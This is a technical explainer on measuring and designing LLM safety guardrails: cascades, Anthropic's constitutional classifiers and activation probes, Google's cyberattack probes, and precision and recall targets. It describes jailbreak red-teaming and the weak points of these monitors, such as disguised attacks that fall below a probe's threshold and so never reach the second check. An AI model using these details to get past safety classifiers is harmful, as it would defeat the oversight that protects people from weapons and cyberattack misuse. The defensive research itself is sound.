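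A common version of this calculation confuses accuracy with specificity. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* warns that five guards with 90% accuracy each will block 41% of legitimate traffic, which is 1 − 0.9⁵. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* gives 40% for the same case, and Bhavsar's *Production Guardrails for AI* also multiplies accuracies. The result is right only if specificity is also 90%. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier with 81% recall and 99% specificity has 90% accuracy, and five of them would block 4.9% of harmless messages. A classifier with 99% recall and 81% specificity also has 90% accuracy, but five of them would block 65% of harmless messages.

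Splunk recommends keeping the combined false-positive rate below 2%. With five independent checks, each could then flag no more than about 0.4% of harmless messages.

A single language model can also apply all the rules in one call. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a UK government chatbot, considered this for its output guardrail. *Output guardrails* (2024) says separate calls would be more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive.

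### Requiring agreement

A product can instead block a message only if several checks agree. The table shows three independent checks, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The last column assumes that 0.1% of messages are harmful.

| Block if | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only check flags it | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Any of three flags it | 99.9% | 3% | 3% |
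| At least two of three flag it | 97.2% | 0.03% | 77% |
| All three flag it | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

Requiring two votes out of three improves both recall and precision over a single check, but this depends on the checks making independent mistakes. If all three made the same mistakes, every row would match the first, and running them would cost three times as much for the same result.

### How a cascade works

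A cascade runs a classifier that uses little compute on every message and sends only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. It blocks a message only if both flag it. Requiring both flags normally lowers recall, so the team sets the first classifier's threshold low enough that it misses very little.

Suppose a cheap classifier passes on 99% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones to an expensive classifier, which flags 96% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the cascade catches about 95 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones.

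| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Sent to the expensive classifier | 99 | 9,990 |
| Blocked | 95 | 100 |

Two classifiers can run in sequence, with a second, more compute-intensive one checking only what the first flags. If the first catches 99% of harmful traffic and the second catches 96% of the harmful traffic it reads, their combined recall is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95%. If the first wrongly flags 10% of harmless traffic and the second wrongly flags 1% of the harmless traffic it reads, the combined false-positive rate is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The second classifier reads only about a tenth of the traffic.

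The team has to measure the expensive classifier on the messages it will receive from the cheap one. Harmless messages that the cheap classifier flags are probably harder for the expensive one to classify too. If the cheap classifier passes on 10% of harmless messages, and these include all of the 1% that the expensive classifier would flag, the expensive classifier flags 10% of the harmless messages it receives. The cascade's false-positive rate is then 1%, the same as for the expensive classifier alone, although the cascade still costs less.

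The cascade also can't recover a harmful message that the cheap classifier passes, so its recall can never exceed 99% in this example. Its cost is

cost per message = cheap classifier + share sent on × expensive classifier

If the cheap classifier costs a third as much to run as the expensive one and passes a tenth of the traffic to it, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for most of this cost, so making it cheaper saves more than passing on fewer messages.

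### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The most detailed public account of a combined system is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers to stop jailbreaks that ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field.

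The "constitution" is a written list of restricted topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each topic, which are then translated, rephrased or rewritten as jailbreak attempts. The researchers train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers, adding ordinary harmless text to both training sets.

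The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one. Adding examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold without causing more false alarms.

After each token, the output classifier predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if its score crosses a threshold. Since either classifier can block, Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. If they had tuned each classifier alone, the two running together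 could easily have exceeded the limit.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone gave a harmful answer to 86% of them, and adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance.

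The false alarms were concentrated in chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A chemistry tutoring service would therefore have a false alarm rate far above the average.

People had also attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how robust a usable product can be.

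In a sample of those attacks, 14% succeeded against Claude's own refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, much more than GuardrailAgent's output check did. The prototype's tendency to refuse probably helped.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude for a week. Of the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions, four got past all eight, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

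### Exchange classifiers

Separate input and output classifiers each score only half of the exchange, so an attacker can try to keep both scores below the threshold. An exchange classifier makes this harder because it scores both halves together.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier pair with such a classifier. It checks the prompt first, then rereads the growing answer in batches, always with the conversation so far. They used their existing input classifier without special training because it also worked well on whole exchanges.

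To compare the two designs, they set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then paid people to attack both. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate per query.

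These counts are too small to show that the exchange classifier is better. If both designs were equally robust and failures were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much.

The failure rate also isn't a miss rate. Two failures in 226,000 queries don't imply 99.999% recall, because attackers send many queries while developing one attack, and an attack that gets only five answers doesn't count as a failure.

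### From two classifiers to a probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the original exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from using a newer, better optimised large classifier, which alone would have cut the cost to about a third.

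They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the main model has already made. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one token, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the constant. The logistic function turns z into a score, as in other classifiers. For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and the constant is −0.5, then z is 0.3 and the score is 0.57. A real probe uses many thousands of activations.

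A probe that reads every layer of a model takes very little computing. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion per token.

A probe on its own doesn't meet the earlier definition of a guardrail, because it uses the main model's internal activations, but it can serve as a guardrail's low-compute stage. A team needs access to those activations to train a probe, so it can't train one for a model that it can reach only through another company's service.

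A single unusual token could make the probe stop a harmless answer, so the researchers average z over 16 tokens during training. If one token has a z of 8 and the other 15 each have −2, the average is about −1.4 and the score is 0.20. Without averaging, the score at the unusual token would be almost 1.

Another difficulty is that the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e^z, using the averaged z, so a token with a z of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a z of −3. The probe can then give the beginning of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless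 one.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with the threshold again set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was better than the small classifier and almost as good as the larger one, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores did, which suggests that the probe's mistakes are more independent of the larger classifier's.

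The final system uses the probe twice. It screens every exchange, and if its score is high enough, the larger classifier reads the exchange too. The system then combines both results:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final z is −0.25 and the score is 0.44. The classifier's output can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe output, but a very high probe output still affects the score.

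### What the live results show

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Because the probe needs almost no computation, the system uses about one-eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

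| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per 100,000 | Relative cost | Refused or flagged on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

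The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain, because one failure in 198,000 queries could easily have been none or three by chance. None of the five recorded failures of the cascade without a probe was universal, but experts working outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for it.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the newer version of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073% of live traffic, the drop is about a third. Both exchange systems without a probe refused less than the final system flagged, so the evidence doesn't show that the probe reduced false alarms. The probe did greatly reduce the compute the system needs.

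The same table shows why a threshold set on public data needs checking on live traffic. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on live traffic the separate classifiers refused nearly twice as many as the exchange classifier.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. That makes it a flag rate, which includes correct flags. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate couldn't be much above 0.05%.

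Precision remains unknown, however. In a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 10 of the million were real attempts to get weapons information, precision could be no higher than 2%, but if 400 were, it could be as high as 80%. Measuring precision would require labeling the flagged queries. Estimating recall on live traffic would also require searching for harmful queries that the system let through.

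All these results come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, chose the questions and graded the answers with language models. They also cover one narrow and unusual subject. Most people never ask about anything close to nerve agents, so a classifier can let almost all traffic through. A toxicity check has to classify insults, jokes and quotations in everyday conversation, and probably couldn't catch most violations while flagging only one message in 2,000.

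### Probes for cyberattacks at Google

Google DeepMind has tested a similar design on requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a harder subject in one respect, because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a cascade with two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, pass the prompt
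- if it is at or above the upper threshold, flag the prompt
- otherwise, ask a language model to decide

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one can flag a prompt without running the language model, which takes more compute than the probe. The probe flags or passes the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weights the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are very rare. The margins of error overlap for most of the combinations tested, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

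The next table compares Flash with two probes working alone. The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. The improved one averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

| Classifier | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
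| Simple probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, which contained up to about a million tokens. It averages scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 50 tokens barely changes the result. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but every extra passage is another chance for a false alarm, just as every extra check is when any one of them can block. One probe built on its highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging scores over ten tokens at a time and then taking the highest average kept both errors low.

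Developers can also improve a probe by changing what the main model reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) follows the user's message with a 29-token instruction to classify it, then runs the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. The main model doesn't have to process the message again. Adding the instruction improved detection on test sets that the probes had not seen in training. Naming the real categories, "malicious" and "benign", in the instruction also raised recall at low false-positive rates for some models.

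Google's improved probe still missed about twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. In these attacks, another language model had rewritten each harmful request as part of a story. A cascade can catch some of them by passing requests with uncertain probe scores to Flash, but attacks that score below the lower threshold never reach Flash.

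## Which targets do teams set, and how can they tell that a target is met?

Most of the targets below come from vendors, tutorials or experimental settings. A team can start from them, but it has to define what its own target means and collect enough labelled messages to check whether it meets that target.

### Published targets

Future AGI's *Evaluating LLM Content Moderation Systems* groups harms by how serious each error is and gives minimum figures for each group. Its *AI Guardrail Metrics in 2026* adds limits on successful jailbreaks and leaked data. The company sells software for these measurements and gives no data to support its figures, so they are conventions rather than findings. OpenAI aims for 90% precision and 90% recall in a tutorial on tuning thresholds automatically.

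| Source | Applies to | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AGI | Self-harm, child sexual abuse material, violent extremism | Recall above 97%, "precision on benign" above 99% | Vendor's view of the costs |
| Future AGI | Hate, harassment, sexual content | Recall above 95%, "precision on benign" above 99% | Vendor's view of the costs |
| Future AGI | Political, medical and financial advice | Recall above 90%, precision above 99.5% | Vendor's view of the costs |
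| Future AGI | Routine toxicity and profanity | Recall above 90%, precision above 99% | Vendor's view of the costs |
| Future AGI | Jailbreaks | Under 1% succeed, for each kind of attack | Vendor's "typical threshold" |
| Future AGI | Card numbers and government IDs | No leaks | Vendor's "typical threshold" |
| OpenAI | Jailbreak check in a tutorial | Precision and recall of 90% | Example values |
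| Splunk | All guardrails together | False-positive rate below 2% | Advice to practitioners |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Weapons questions | 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused | Setting for comparing designs |
| Hsu and Berlin | Each type of personal data | At most 0.1% of chatbot conversations wrongly flagged | Setting for comparing detectors |

Future AGI gives inconsistent figures. In the questions and answers at the end of the moderation guide, it asks for only 95% recall on self-harm and accepts that 97% of harmless messages pass instead of 99%, which allows three times as many false alarms. For political content, it accepts 85% recall.

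OpenAI's pair of targets is less strict than it seems, because the tutorial recommends a test set with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. On such a set, a guardrail with 90% precision and 90% recall flags about 10% of harmless messages. If 1% of live messages were harmful, the same guardrail's precision would be about 8%.

The 1% limit on jailbreaks applies only to attacks that get a harmful answer from the main model, so it isn't a recall target. In the test with Llama-3-8B described earlier, 10% of attacks succeeded without any guardrail. A guardrail could meet the limit by stopping nine in ten of those, even if it missed every attack that would have failed anyway.

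In developer guidance from 2024, Google recommends using measures such as precision and recall to choose a threshold, but gives no figures. It also advises teams to review what the classifier filters unnecessarily.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated content moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed why accuracy in the literal sense isn't enough. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%.

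Under the EU's reporting template, as reproduced by Lexaris, services report precision and recall as well as accuracy. Services had to start collecting the data in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format from eight large platforms and found data quality problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The published precision and recall figures probably warrant caution too.

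### The error in "precision on benign"

Future AGI measures "precision on benign" on a set of messages that are all harmless. Precision is meaningless on such a set because there are no true positives, so it is 0% if the guardrail flags anything and undefined if it flags nothing. A guardrail that flags one of 10,000 harmless messages gets the same precision as one that flags 9,000.

The right measure is specificity, the share of harmless messages that the guardrail lets through. Future AGI's guide also includes this measure but calls it "recall on benign". If "precision on benign" means specificity, a target above 99% requires a false-positive rate below 1%.

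The wrong name could lead a reader to think that 99 of every 100 flags are correct. As calculated earlier, only about nine would be correct at a 1% false-positive rate if 0.1% of traffic were harmful.

### What a target has to name

"95% recall" on its own isn't a usable target. A team also has to name:

- the policy, including its version, because a new definition of harassment changes which flags are correct
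- the side of the model that the guardrail checks, and what it does with a flagged message
- the unit, such as a message, an identifier or a whole conversation
- the traffic that the test messages come from
- the threshold, fixed before the test, because a threshold chosen on the test messages makes the result look too good
- a limit on the other kind of error, because a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall
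- the interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the test result

The table gives an example for each of the three risks, using the online shop from earlier. The pass marks in the last row are stricter than the limits because the whole 95% interval must meet the limit.

| | Toxicity | Personal data | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Harassment policy, version 3 | Names, addresses, phone and card numbers of private people | Attempts to get a forbidden answer; harmless requests in jailbreak templates don't count |
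| Side and action | Input: blocks a review before the assistant publishes it | Input and output: masks the chat before the shop stores it | Input: reroutes the prompt to an assistant that can't give refunds |
| Unit | One review | One whole chat | One prompt |
| Traffic | Last month's reviews | Last month's chats that contain personal data | Ten kinds of attack not used in training, and last month's harmless prompts |
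| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Main limit | Precision of at least 90% | No personal data left in at least 95% of chats | Recall of at least 90% for each kind of attack |
| Limit on the other error | Recall of at least 60% | At most 5% of chats lose a detail that staff need | False-positive rate of at most 0.5% |
| Pass mark | About 372 of 400 flags correct, and 322 of 500 abusive reviews caught | About 964 of 1,000 chats clean, and at most 36 missing a needed detail | 189 of 200 attacks caught for each kind, and at most 7 of 3,000 harmless prompts flagged |

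The numbers are only illustrations, since the right limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does. The target for personal data is hard to meet. If each chat contains ten identifiers, a detector has to find about 99.5% of identifiers to catch all ten in 95% of chats, as calculated earlier.

### How many test messages are enough?

If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the chance that it flags none of 3,000 is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that tests 3,000 harmless messages and sees no false alarms can therefore be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. For other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages, so a team that sees no false alarms in 30,000 can say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

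The same rule applies to leaks, so a team can't prove by testing that it has met a "no leaks" target. If the team checks 3,000 answers and finds no leaked card numbers, the product could still leak card numbers in up to 0.1% of answers.

A team that accepts only a perfect result will also reject many good guardrails. A guardrail with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% meets the 0.1% limit, but has only about a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 messages. The team can allow a few errors if it runs a larger test. One false alarm in about 4,700 messages, or two in about 6,300, also shows a rate below 0.1%.

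The team needs a confidence interval around the measured recall. A guardrail that catches 95 of 100 attacks could have a true recall from about 89% to 98%.

| Attacks caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 475 of 500 | 95% | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% | 94.0% to 95.9% |

None of these results shows that recall is at least 95%. A test with 500 attacks would show that only if the guardrail caught about 485 of them, or 97%. Future AGI recommends 500 to 2,000 attacks for each category of harm. With 500, a guardrail could miss at most seven and still show that it met the 97% target.

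OpenAI's tutorial uses only eight jailbreak attempts and eight harmless prompts. The tuning program starts at a threshold of 0.95, where the check catches six of the eight attempts. When the program lowers the threshold to 0.90, the check catches all eight, and the program records that both targets are met. With eight attempts, recall can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the check must catch all of them to reach 90%. Catching eight out of eight is consistent with a true recall as low as 63%, and no false alarms in eight harmless prompts is consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 37%.

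The tutorial's program also mistakenly tunes a second check, for off-topic prompts, on the same 16 messages, which apparently have no labels for that check. The program therefore calculates a recall of zero and lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.85. But recall is undefined when a test set has no positive examples, and lowering the threshold can then only add false alarms. A tuning program should stop in this case.

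Testing several groups separately makes a target harder to pass. In the jailbreak example above, a guardrail with a true recall of 95% for each of the ten kinds of attack has about a 70% chance of catching at least 189 of 200 attacks of any one kind, but only about a 3% chance of doing so for all ten. The shop could test more attacks of each kind, so that a guardrail whose true recall is well above the 90% limit rarely fails by chance.

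These intervals account only for chance in choosing the test messages, and they are valid only if those messages are independent and resemble the live ones. A team learns much less from a thousand rewrites of ten requests than from a thousand different requests. The intervals also don't account for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Measuring precision on live traffic

Live precision is fairly easy to measure. The team takes a random sample of flagged messages, has reviewers label them under the policy, and calculates the share that violate it. With a sample of 400 and a precision of around 80%, the result is accurate to within about four percentage points. Ideally, the team also mixes in some unflagged messages so that reviewers don't know which ones the guardrail flagged, since they may be inclined to agree with it.

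Before a guardrail blocks anything, a team can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without intervening. Future AGI recommends doing this for two to four weeks, with an exception for severe cases such as card numbers. It then suggests thresholds that flag the top 1% or 2% of scores. Such a threshold determines how many messages are flagged, not the error rate. If only 0.1% of messages are harmful, flagging the top 1% limits precision to 10% even if the guardrail catches every harmful message.

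Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because many users never appeal. Suppose a product blocks 1,000 messages, 50 users appeal, and reviewers reverse 20 of those blocks. If the reviewers are always right, 20 of the 50 appealed blocks were wrong and 30 were correct. Nobody has checked the other 950, so precision could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

Appeals are still useful for finding mistakes. Under the EU template, platforms report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they upheld or reversed. This includes complaints about decisions not to act on a user's report. Reversals of those decisions can reveal misses. Adding mistakes found through appeals to the random sample would make the guardrail look worse than it is, so they belong in a separate set of known failures.

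### Measuring recall on live traffic

Recall is much harder to measure because the team has to find harmful messages that the guardrail didn't flag. Wei and colleagues calculate it from two counts. The number of true positives is the number of flags multiplied by precision, and the number of misses is the number of unflagged messages multiplied by the share of them that are harmful. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and misses.

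Harmful messages that a guardrail misses are hard to find by random sampling because they are so rare among unflagged messages. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones, and a guardrail with 95% recall misses 50 of them. Only about one unflagged message in 20,000 is a miss. A team that labels a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages has about a 60% chance of finding no misses.

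Wei and colleagues calculated how many random labels a team needs to estimate a rare rate to within 20% of its value.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |
| 0.005% (one in 20,000) | About 1.9 million |

The last row extends their formula to the misses in this example. Few teams could pay people to label so many messages each month.

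Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling to reduce the labeling work. A classifier scores the unflagged messages, and the team groups them by score. The team labels a small sample from each group to see where the misses are, then labels more in the groups where the estimate is least certain. It then scales each group's result up to the size of the group. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still provide the labels.

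In simulations on toxic comments, the best version of the method halved the number of labels needed. It saved between 15% and 42% of the labels when used to measure the share of personal attacks that moderators removed on six Reddit forums. This share, the moderators' recall, ranged from about 10% on the politics forum to 84% on a legal-advice forum. These figures are upper limits because they are based on the assumption that every removal was correct.

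Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a related method that Pinterest uses every day. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content, so it chooses posts with a probability roughly proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

If two posts have the same number of views but one has 50 times the risk score, Pinterest is about 50 times as likely to choose it. The calculation corrects for this by weighting each chosen post by one divided by its probability of selection. The constant gives even a post with a score near zero some chance of selection. In a chat product, where each message usually has one reader, a team could leave out the views.

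This method raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. But relying more heavily on the score can widen the interval. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts received very large weights.

Sampling by score can't fully solve the problem when misses are rare. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses in the earlier example are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. The team labels 2,000 of these, finds eight misses and correctly estimates 40. It then labels 8,000 of the remaining 988,000 or so and finds none. By the rule of three, the miss rate in that group could still be as high as 3 in 8,000, or about 370 misses. After 10,000 labels, recall could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, even without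 counting the uncertainty in the estimate of 40.

The team should choose its sample with a different classifier from the guardrail's, because a sample based on the guardrail's own scores will rarely include the harmful messages that it scores very low. Even with a second classifier, a team will often have to report recall on a fixed set of attacks and, separately, an upper limit on misses in live traffic. User reports can't supply the missing recall figure for live traffic. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to how much violating content people saw.

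### Errors in the labels

Pinterest has a language model label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Wei and colleagues insist on human labels because a classifier's errors bias the estimate. Pinterest tries to control that bias by comparing the model's labels with those of policy experts and sending a random subsample to human reviewers.

When harm is rare, even a tiny labelling error rate can ruin the estimate. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content violates a policy. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false.

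The effect on recall is worse, because misses are even rarer. In the earlier example of a million messages, the same labeller would report about 1,000 false misses alongside the 50 real ones, so a guardrail with 95% recall would appear to have about 48%. The team therefore has to recheck every reported miss. Rechecking about 1,050 messages is feasible, but it won't remove every error. Dobi and colleagues found that their labeller's false positives were mostly borderline cases, on which a second reviewer may make the same mistake. Pinterest sends the most influential cases to policy experts.

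Before labelling a large set, a team can test whether its policy is clear enough by having two people label the same messages. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If two people each mark 10% of messages as harmful, they would agree on 82% of messages by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Future AGI requires at least 0.7 and tells teams that fall below it to rewrite the policy instead of collecting more labels.

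Future AGI elsewhere gives the limit as disagreement on 30% of labels, but that is a much weaker test. If each person marked half of the messages as harmful and they disagreed on 30%, kappa would be only 0.4.

### Results by language and group

A guardrail can meet its overall target while performing poorly for one group of users. Future AGI gives the example of an average F1 of 84% that combines 92% in English, 78% in Spanish and 71% in Hindi. Under the EU template, the largest platforms report results for each official language.

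Each group needs its own test messages. Showing a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless messages for one language, and 72,000 for all 24 official EU languages. Among 24 separate 95% intervals, one or two will probably miss the true rate by chance, so a team should retest a language that narrowly fails before changing its threshold.

Pinterest records how many views each sampled post received in each country and part of the site, so it can calculate separate results for each group from a single sample. The method works less well for small groups, which may have few or no violating posts in the sample. A guardrail team could use the same method to get results by language, but would probably still need to collect extra messages for its less common languages and for dialects it can't identify reliably.

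### Drift

A guardrail that met its target at launch may later miss it because the traffic, the attacks, the policy or the classifier has changed. Future AGI illustrates this with a threshold of 0.72 that gives 96% recall in February and 89% in May, though it gives no data to support the example. It recommends checking thresholds every month, or every week while attackers are testing the product.

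Future AGI also suggests an alert when a daily measure moves more than two standard deviations from its average over the past 28 days. If the measure is normally distributed around a stable average, this happens by chance on about 4.6% of days. A team that tracks eight independent measures would get about 11 false alerts a month. A slow decline may still go unnoticed, because the 28-day average falls with it.

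Pinterest compares weekly averages instead and alerts the responsible person only when the change is large enough for its sample to detect reliably. With 10,000 to 100,000 labelled posts a day, the smallest such change is about 5% to 6.5% in relative terms, depending on the policy. After an alert, Pinterest labels the same posts again before accepting that the change is real.

A change in the labeller can look like a change in the traffic. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between language models given the same labelling task. Pinterest therefore fixes the model version where it can and tests each new one against expert labels. When a policy changes, it sometimes relabels older samples to keep the results comparable.

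A guardrail team can find the cause of a change more easily if it runs the guardrail every month on a fixed set of labelled messages. If the scores on those messages change, the classifier or its settings must have changed, as happened when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. If the scores stay the same but the flag rate on live traffic rises, the traffic has changed, and the team needs a fresh sample to learn whether the extra flags are correct.
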